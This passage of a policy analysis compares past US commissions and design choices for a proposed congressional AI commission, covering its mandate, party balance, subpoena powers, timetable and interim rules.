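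Two American commissions on public finances fit Tama's account fairly well. In 1983, when Social Security was about to run short of money, a commission under Alan Greenspan helped President Reagan and congressional Democrats agree on changes to the program. Obama's 2010 commission on the federal debt had no such deadline, and only 11 of its 18 members supported its plan. Tama blames the division partly on the 12 members who were sitting legislators and faced the same party pressures as their colleagues in Congress. A former commission director writing for the Hoover Institution thought the 11–7 vote "surpassed all reasonable expectations" because so many members backed a controversial plan, while Tama was explaining why Congress did not adopt it.

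Several investigations on Light's list involved private industry. He gave his highest score to those on traffic safety in 1965, the savings and loan crisis in 1987 and the collapse of Enron in 2001, and his lowest to those on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and mine safety in 2007. So a crisis in a private industry can lead to major changes but does not guarantee them, even when the crisis is a nuclear accident.

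These changes can also take much longer than two years. Light gives Representative Henry Waxman's 1993 investigation of the tobacco industry a fairly high score because it released internal company documents, changed public attitudes and encouraged states to sue. But Congress did not let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco until 15 years later, so the investigation would have failed Tama's two-year test.

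### Comparing the nine main cases

The table compares the main bodies that Congress or the proposers of an AI commission could use as models, along with Asilomar and the 2026 accord.

| Body | After a crisis? | Mandate | Serving legislators | Draft text | Agreement | Follow-up | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | No | All atomic energy | All 18 | Wrote bills | Usually | Permanent oversight | Major laws, including those of 1954 and 1957 |
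| Asilomar conference | No | Laboratory hazards | None | Guidance, not bills | Nearly unanimous | NIH wrote and revised rules | Nothing |
| 9/11 Commission | Yes | Broad | None | None in its report | Unanimous | Members' private campaign | Major laws in 2004 and 2007 |
| AI commission (NSCAI) | No | AI for security | None | Yes | Consensus | Seven months, then a private successor | At least 19 recommendations in one defense act, by its own count |
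| Cyberspace commission | No | Cyber defense | 4 of 14 | Yes | Unclear | Yearly scores | About 25 recommendations in one defense act, by its own count |
| Biotechnology commission | No | Biotechnology and security | 4 of 11 | Members introduced bills | Unclear | Long campaign | 26 provisions in full or part, by its own count |
| Senate AI forums | No | Nearly all AI policy | All four hosts | No | Hosts agreed | Left to committees | A few related provisions |
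| House AI task force | No | Nearly all AI policy | All 24 | No | Members agreed | Some members wrote later bills | No clear example |
| 2026 AI accord | Yes | Company safety controls | None | Text of the pledge | All signers | White House deadlines | Nothing |

The 9/11 Commission supports Tama's emphasis on crises, because it was the only temporary body that led to a major reorganization of government. The Senate forums and the House task force also fit his findings, since they had broad mandates and no crisis, and little of their work became law. But the 9/11 Commission had only one of Tama's three advantages, the crisis, because Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate. It still received the highest score in his study.

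The commissions on AI, cybersecurity and biotechnology fit this pattern less well. Congress created all three without a crisis, which should have left them with little influence, yet it has enacted a substantial number of provisions from each. The annual defense bill probably explains much of this, because a commission that can use it does not have to wait for a disaster to get its proposals enacted. Many of the provisions were also small, and Tama's test concerns a commission's main recommendations. But Congress enacted one of the cyberspace commission's most prominent proposals, the National Cyber Director, within a year.

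Having legislators as members had no consistent effect. Tama wrote in Good Authority in 2021 that the most effective commissions tend to be made up of prominent people who do not hold public office. The same article cites the cyberspace commission's 25 enacted recommendations as a success, although two serving legislators led that commission. Legislators may make agreement harder on taxes and spending, where the parties are far apart, but may help get recommendations enacted on subjects where the parties already agree.

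Agreement among members doesn't distinguish the successful bodies from the unsuccessful ones either. At least seven of the nine reached broad agreement, and their results ranged from major laws to none. Drafting bills looks more promising, but these cases can't show whether it would help a commission that wanted to regulate civilian AI. The AI and cyberspace commissions both drafted bills and did well, while the forums and the task force drafted none and did poorly. But the two commissions also worked on security and could get their proposals into the defense bill, which may explain their success.

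Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of six features, especially when some of the features nearly always occur together. The sample is also not random. People who propose an AI commission cite the 9/11 Commission because it succeeded, and are less likely to mention the many commissions that Congress ignored. The cases are not fully independent of Tama's theory, because the AI commission received his advice before its first full meeting. Better evidence would require a larger sample, including crises and similar bills without commissions, and someone other than the commissions would have to count what was adopted.

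## Design choices for a new AI process

There are too few cases to show which features make a commission succeed, but whoever drafts the next AI bill still has to choose a design. Earlier bodies on the federal budget, the 2008 financial crisis and military bases can help because their designs differed so much. The details in the table come from Brookings' *When and why does Congress create fiscal commissions?* and the survey of commissions that Wright introduced.

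| Body | Members | How its work could take effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security commission, 1981–1983 | Outsiders and seven lawmakers | As advice | Basis of a 1983 law |
| Base-closure commissions, five rounds from 1988 to 2005 | 7 to 12 outsiders | Automatically, unless Congress rejected the whole list | More than 350 bases closed |
| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2009–2011 | 10 outsiders; Democratic leaders chose 6 and Republicans 4 | Findings only | Report split along party lines |
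| Fiscal commission, 2010 | 12 legislators and 6 others | As advice to Congress, if 14 members agreed | 11 votes |
| Deficit "super committee," 2011 | 12 legislators, 6 from each party | As a bill, with automatic spending cuts if it failed | No agreement, so the cuts took effect |

### Facts, a bargain or a bill

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to find facts and listed 22 possible causes for it to examine. The commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses. But it reported in 2011, the year after Congress passed its main response to the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act.

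An AI commission could investigate the July breach of Hugging Face in the same way. Shared facts might narrow the disagreement among senators about how dangerous the newest models are. But the financial crisis commission split over the causes it was investigating, so a commission limited to fact-finding can still divide by party.

The Social Security commission failed to agree at first, but it produced a bargain after a smaller group of its members met privately, often with senior White House officials. The retirement fund was months from running out of money, and both President Reagan and the Democratic speaker, Tip O'Neill, backed the result. The fiscal commission of 2010 also sought a bargain, but it had no such deadline and only weak support from party leaders.

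A joint committee with legislative powers could save time by writing a bill, but Congress already has several AI bills. It lacks a deal that enough Republicans and Democrats would accept, so the case for a body that negotiates is stronger than the case for one that writes bills or investigates. A negotiating body needs members whom party leaders trust, while an investigation needs independent members and strong powers to collect evidence.

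### How broad the mandate should be

A narrow mandate makes agreement easier and suits a short deadline. The financial crisis commission had a very broad mandate. Charles Blahous, who had directed a presidential commission, wrote in late 2010 that the financial crisis panel was "essentially disintegrating" because most of its members had refused to meet the deadline in its founding law.

The argument for a broad mandate is that members need something to trade. The fiscal commission could offer spending cuts to Republicans and tax increases to Democrats. An AI commission limited to discussing safety tests would have nothing to offer members who want a single set of national rules in place of state laws.

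A mandate confined to frontier models could still cover testing, liability and preemption, which would leave room to trade concessions. The Warner–Rounds bill instead covers many economic subjects but not frontier safety. A private commission is already spending a year on AI and jobs, according to the Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*. Its leaders are Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under Biden, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican speaker of the House. Its work makes a public commission on the same subject less urgent than one on safety.

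### Party balance and the voting threshold

Under the Warner–Rounds bill, Democratic leaders would choose six of the ten voting members in the new Congress. The best argument for an uneven split is that an even one can produce deadlock, since, as Straus warns, neither party may be able to form a majority. The super committee had six members from each party and reached no agreement.

But Democrats gain little from a commission that only Democrats support. They won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026), so they can pass bills there alone. In the Senate, even with 56 seats, they would need four Republicans to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 32 Republican representatives. A commission could help Democrats win those votes, and splitting its members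 evenly between the parties would make its support for a bill more persuasive to Republicans.

A high voting threshold also protects the minority, but the fiscal commission's was too high. Its plan needed 14 of 18 votes, or 78 percent, more than the Senate needs to end debate or Congress needs to override a veto. The plan won 61 percent of the members and failed. Tama's *In Defense of Blue-Ribbon Commissions* points out that Obama's deficit proposals soon drew heavily on the plan's ideas, and Congress later enacted parts of it. With a lower threshold, the commission could have sent Congress an official recommendation, though the recommendation might still have failed there because of weak support from the leaders.

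A strict threshold can also lead members to agree on vague language. Seven votes would be a reasonable compromise for a ten-member AI commission. A majority of six would need at least one vote from the other side, and in an even split either side would need at least two. The Warner–Rounds bill requires only a majority of members present.

### Serving legislators

Legislators who serve on a commission can sponsor its proposals and tell the other members what fellow legislators would accept. But they have little time. Lee Hamilton, the vice chair of the 9/11 Commission, argued against putting members of Congress on a proposed commission on the January 6 attack because they could not give it their full attention.

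Legislators also bring their parties' disputes with them. On the fiscal commission, Paul Ryan, then the leading Republican on the House Budget Committee, voted against the plan. His vote hurt the commission, but it was also an early sign of the opposition the plan would face in the House. The super committee, made up entirely of legislators, broke down over taxes.

A commission that has to negotiate a deal should probably include a few legislators close to their leaders. Such legislators are less necessary for an investigation. A later Senate proposal for a fiscal commission divided the roles differently, with 12 voting legislators and four outside experts who could only advise.

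### Company members

People who work at AI companies know how the models behave and which rules would be practical. If they help write a compromise, their employers may also be less likely to fight it. But they would be voting on rules for their employers, much as some members of the 2019–2021 AI commission voted on advice that could benefit their own companies.

Besides testifying, company experts could serve without votes, as the four deputy secretaries would under the Warner–Rounds bill.

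The bill instead bars anyone with "any personal or financial interest" in the commission's duties. Read strictly, that could exclude a professor whose retirement fund owns Nvidia shares, and the bill assigns nobody to judge doubtful cases. A better rule would name the disqualifying interests, such as current employment at an AI company or a large shareholding in one.

Companies could still influence a commission that excluded their employees. The U.S. Senate text bars the commission from accepting gifts of money but allows donated services and property, which could include computing time or special access to a model. The private commission on jobs invites corporate funding. A public commission should at least publish what it accepts and from whom.

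### Subpoenas and open meetings

Supporters of subpoena power can cite the financial crisis commission, whose chair, Phil Angelides, said that the credit rating company Moody's began producing documents only after receiving a subpoena. The leaders of the 9/11 Commission thought the mere threat of a subpoena made people cooperate.

Opponents of subpoena power worry that a commission would use it to search for trade secrets or embarrass a political enemy. Requiring both parties to consent to a subpoena guards against that, but it also lets either party protect a company by refusing. The financial crisis commission had a better balanced rule, under which one minority appointee's agreement could be enough.

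How a commission can enforce its subpoenas also matters. The 9/11 Commission could ask a federal court to enforce one. The Warner–Rounds bill relies on the criminal law against contempt of Congress, so a federal prosecutor would have to bring the case. A company on good terms with the administration might therefore risk defying a subpoena.

Closed meetings make it easier for members to change their minds or offer concessions, as the Social Security commission found. But the details of that commission's debates are still not widely known, so outsiders can't judge which arguments or interests prevailed. The Warner–Rounds bill would exempt its commission from the federal laws on open meetings and public records. A court applied both laws to the earlier AI commission. The new commission would have to publish its interim report but would not have to hold public hearings.

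Congress has exempted some commissions from the open-meetings law while still requiring public hearings or a public report. An AI commission could similarly hear testimony and publish evidence publicly, with exceptions for security and trade secrets, but negotiate in private.

### Draft text and staff who remain

When a commission drafts its own bill, a congressional committee has less work to do and is less likely to misunderstand the advice. Drafting also forces members to settle details that a general recommendation can leave open, such as which companies a rule covers, and this can break up an agreement that depended on vague wording. The Warner–Rounds bill would require its commission to make legislative recommendations but not to draft them as statutes.

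A U.S. Senate draft for a new fiscal commission is stricter, because the bill carrying out the commission's plan would contain only legislative text that the commission had approved.

Somebody also has to explain and defend the text afterward. Staff who stay on may lobby for their own ideas long after circumstances have changed, but without them the advice may have no defenders. The Warner–Rounds commission would have only 120 days to explain and defend its advice. A year would let its staff follow a bill through at least one round of committee work.

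Borrowed staff can also help after they return to their usual jobs, where they may be able to carry out recommendations they helped write. NSCAI's *Final Report* credits federal agencies with lending the AI commission civilian and military personnel.

Borrowing staff also creates conflicts of interest. Congress barred a commission on spaceflight accidents from using NASA employees, and an AI commission could apply the same rule to people on leave from AI companies. But it would then have trouble hiring enough experts, because the Warner–Rounds bill caps staff pay at a federal rate ($163,500 a year in 2022) far below what those companies pay experienced researchers.

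### Could AI rules take effect unless Congress objects?

The base-closure commissions did not have to persuade Congress to pass anything. The Congressional Research Service's *“Fast Track” Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015) explains the procedure under the 1990 law.

1. The defense secretary proposes closures, and the commission writes the final list.
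2. The president accepts or rejects the whole list. If he accepts it, he sends it to Congress.
3. Members of Congress have 10 days to introduce a resolution rejecting the list. The law fixes the wording, so nobody can use the resolution to save a single base.
4. The armed services committees have until 20 days after the president sends the list. If a committee does nothing, the resolution goes to the floor without it.
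5. Any member can then ask for a vote. Debate on the resolution lasts no more than two hours, members cannot amend it, and a simple majority passes it.
6. The resolution must become law within 45 days, not counting long recesses, or before that year's session ends, if that comes sooner. The president would probably veto it, since he has just approved the list, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber.
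7. If the resolution fails, the defense secretary closes the bases.

Members introduced ten of these resolutions between 1989 and 2005. Five came to a vote, and all lost heavily. The closest vote was in 2005, when the House rejected one 85 to 324.

This process is attractive for AI because the rules would take effect if Congress did nothing, and Congress has had trouble passing a bill. But the president can stop the list at step 2, and the current president opposes AI legislation. If Congress removed that step, it would still have to find someone to carry out the rules. The defense secretary could close bases because the government owned them. No official has similar power over private AI companies, and commission members chosen by congressional leaders cannot constitutionally issue binding rules themselves. Congress would first have to give an agency the power to regulate, which it has been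 unable to do.

The procedure also depends on an agreed goal. Congress accepted base closures when the Cold War was ending and lawmakers wanted to save money. When the Pentagon asked for another round in 2015, Congress did not authorize one. According to *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, no commission has submitted a list since 2005.

The procedure could work better for technical details after Congress has passed a basic law. For example, if companies already had to test frontier models, an expert panel could meet every six months to update the list of dangerous abilities the tests must cover. The regulator would adopt each update unless Congress rejected it. This would help the rules keep pace with the technology, while Congress would still decide whether tests were mandatory.

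A more modest option is a guaranteed vote. A House bill to create a fiscal commission would have required both chambers to vote on the commission's plan without amendments. The House Budget Committee approved that bill 22 to 12 in January 2024. A guaranteed vote would get an AI proposal past the committees that most bills never leave, and the law creating the process could also let the Senate pass the proposal by a simple majority. The president could still veto the proposal.

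Congress can also break this kind of promise, because each chamber controls its own procedures and can set aside a fast-track law without passing a new one. In 1989 the House postponed its base-closure vote, and in 2005 it let only the majority leader or his designee call for one.

### What "balance" means

Many sponsors of AI bodies promise to balance safety and progress, but they can mean quite different things.

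Sometimes they mean a trade-off, in which more safety means less progress and somebody has to decide how much progress to give up. Suppose a law required 30 days of government testing before each release. The Atlantic Council estimated that a new frontier model comes out roughly every two weeks, and at that pace several tests would run at once. With enough testers, companies could release as many models each year as they do now, each a month later. A commission could then ask whether a better chance of catching a dangerous model is worth a month's delay. With too few testers, a queue would form and the delay would grow.

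Other measures serve both goals. Better protection for model weights makes misuse less likely and also keeps American technology from competitors. Protection against AI-assisted hacking has similar appeal. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Republican Mike Rounds jointly asked the administration to address AI safety and cyberattacks together (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). A commission can agree on such measures quickly, but doing so doesn't help it decide what to do about a safeguard with real drawbacks.

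Balance can also mean giving promotion and regulation to separate agencies, as Congress did with nuclear power in 1974. The federal center that tests AI models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which, as Baird notes, builds consensus standards and does not regulate. The institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. A separate safety agency would have no duty to promote the industry, but it might undervalue the benefits of a model it delayed. Congress or the president would still have to weigh safety against promotion when the two agencies disagreed.

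Critics can fairly object that "balance" is often a way to avoid choosing. The House Democrats' AI commission is to hold briefings "promoting AI's innovative benefits and necessary guardrails," according to Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. That wording would not help a member decide whether to delay a particular model. A bipartisan compromise can also disappoint the people it is meant to protect. Roll Call reported that a safety group thought Obernolte and Trahan's June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

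Congress could prevent evasion by writing hard cases into the mandate, much as it gave the financial crisis commission a list of possible causes. An AI commission might have to answer questions such as these:

- If a model fails a containment test while a Chinese company is about to release a similar one, who decides whether to release it?
- How long may a safety review last before the company can go ahead?
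- Does the company have to show that the model is safe, or does the government have to show that it is dangerous?

The opposite worry is that a mandate that mentions only safety would lose the support of half of Congress. The Warner–Rounds bill has a broader purpose. Technology companies support it, and FedScoop reports praise from the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. The bill may have attracted this range of support because of its broader purpose, but also because it asks so little of AI companies.

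"Half of Congress" also overstates the problem. Hawley, a Republican, already wants mandatory testing, and *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found legislators more willing to regulate AI, though not necessarily soon. A safety commission might attract the handful of Republican senators needed to end debate, but winning enough Republicans to override a veto would be much harder.

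Congress could limit the commission to safety but require it to estimate what each proposal would cost American companies. That would give Republicans who worry about competition a reason to take part, without letting the commission spend its time on easier subjects.

### A worked timetable

The dates below follow from the Warner–Rounds bill, assuming the new Congress passes it and it becomes law on March 1, 2027. That is optimistic, since the current version has been in committee since March 2026.

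| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 15, 2027 | Deadline for appointing members |
| April 30, 2027 | Deadline for the first meeting |
| October 1, 2027 | Interim report |
| April 1, 2028 | Final report |
| May 31, 2028 | Four cabinet secretaries submit their assessments |
| July 29, 2028 | Commission closes |
| January 3, 2029 | Congress ends and unpassed bills lapse |

Congress would have nine months to act on the final report, including a summer recess and a presidential election, and the commission would close by the midpoint of that period. April would suit proposals for the annual defense bill, which the armed services committees write in spring and summer, but other committees handle most of this commission's subjects, such as taxes and unemployment insurance.

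Counting the commission's deadline from enactment, as the bill does, is better than counting it from the first meeting, provided that the leaders choose members and a staff director while Congress is still considering the bill. If the commission needed six months to get organized, it would have only seven left before its final report. Counting from the first meeting would protect its working time, but if that meeting slipped to September 2027 and the commission kept its full 11 months, the report would not arrive until August 2028, in the middle of the campaign.

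If Congress created Baird's commission on the same day as the Warner–Rounds commission, its first report would be due in six months, by September 1, 2027, only a month before the Warner–Rounds interim report. The two reports would differ more in content than in timing. Baird's commission would give its first answers on how to regulate AI, while the Warner–Rounds commission would give estimates of jobs and tax revenue and wait until the following April to give legislative advice.

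A joint committee would save time only if both chambers gave it real authority over AI bills, which existing committee chairs would probably resist. It could start drafting as soon as it had members, perhaps using the FRONTIER Act as its first text, but legislators can already draft quickly. A month after the bill's introduction, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models and hold a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*), but the bill still has not advanced.

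### What to do in the meantime

Companies release models so often that even a commission that met its deadline would be advising on models that did not exist when its members joined. One remedy is to have the commission send Congress draft provisions every few months, as the AI commission did in 2020.

Congress could also adopt temporary rules while the commission works. The government safety reviews and embedded reviewers that Baird wants would provide the most protection, but they would face the same obstacles as a permanent law. A duty to report serious incidents would be easier to pass, and the reports would give the commission evidence without a subpoena. Congress would not need to pass anything to leave existing state laws on frontier AI in force until the commission finishes.

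Temporary rules need an end date, and the super committee shows why Congress should choose carefully what happens on that date. Congress threatened $1.2 trillion in automatic cuts to make the committee agree on a better plan, but the committee failed and the cuts took effect. If temporary AI rules expire, companies that dislike them will have a reason to stall. If the rules continue until Congress replaces them, those companies will have a reason to negotiate, but supporters of strict rules may not. Congress should therefore write temporary rules that both parties could tolerate for several years.
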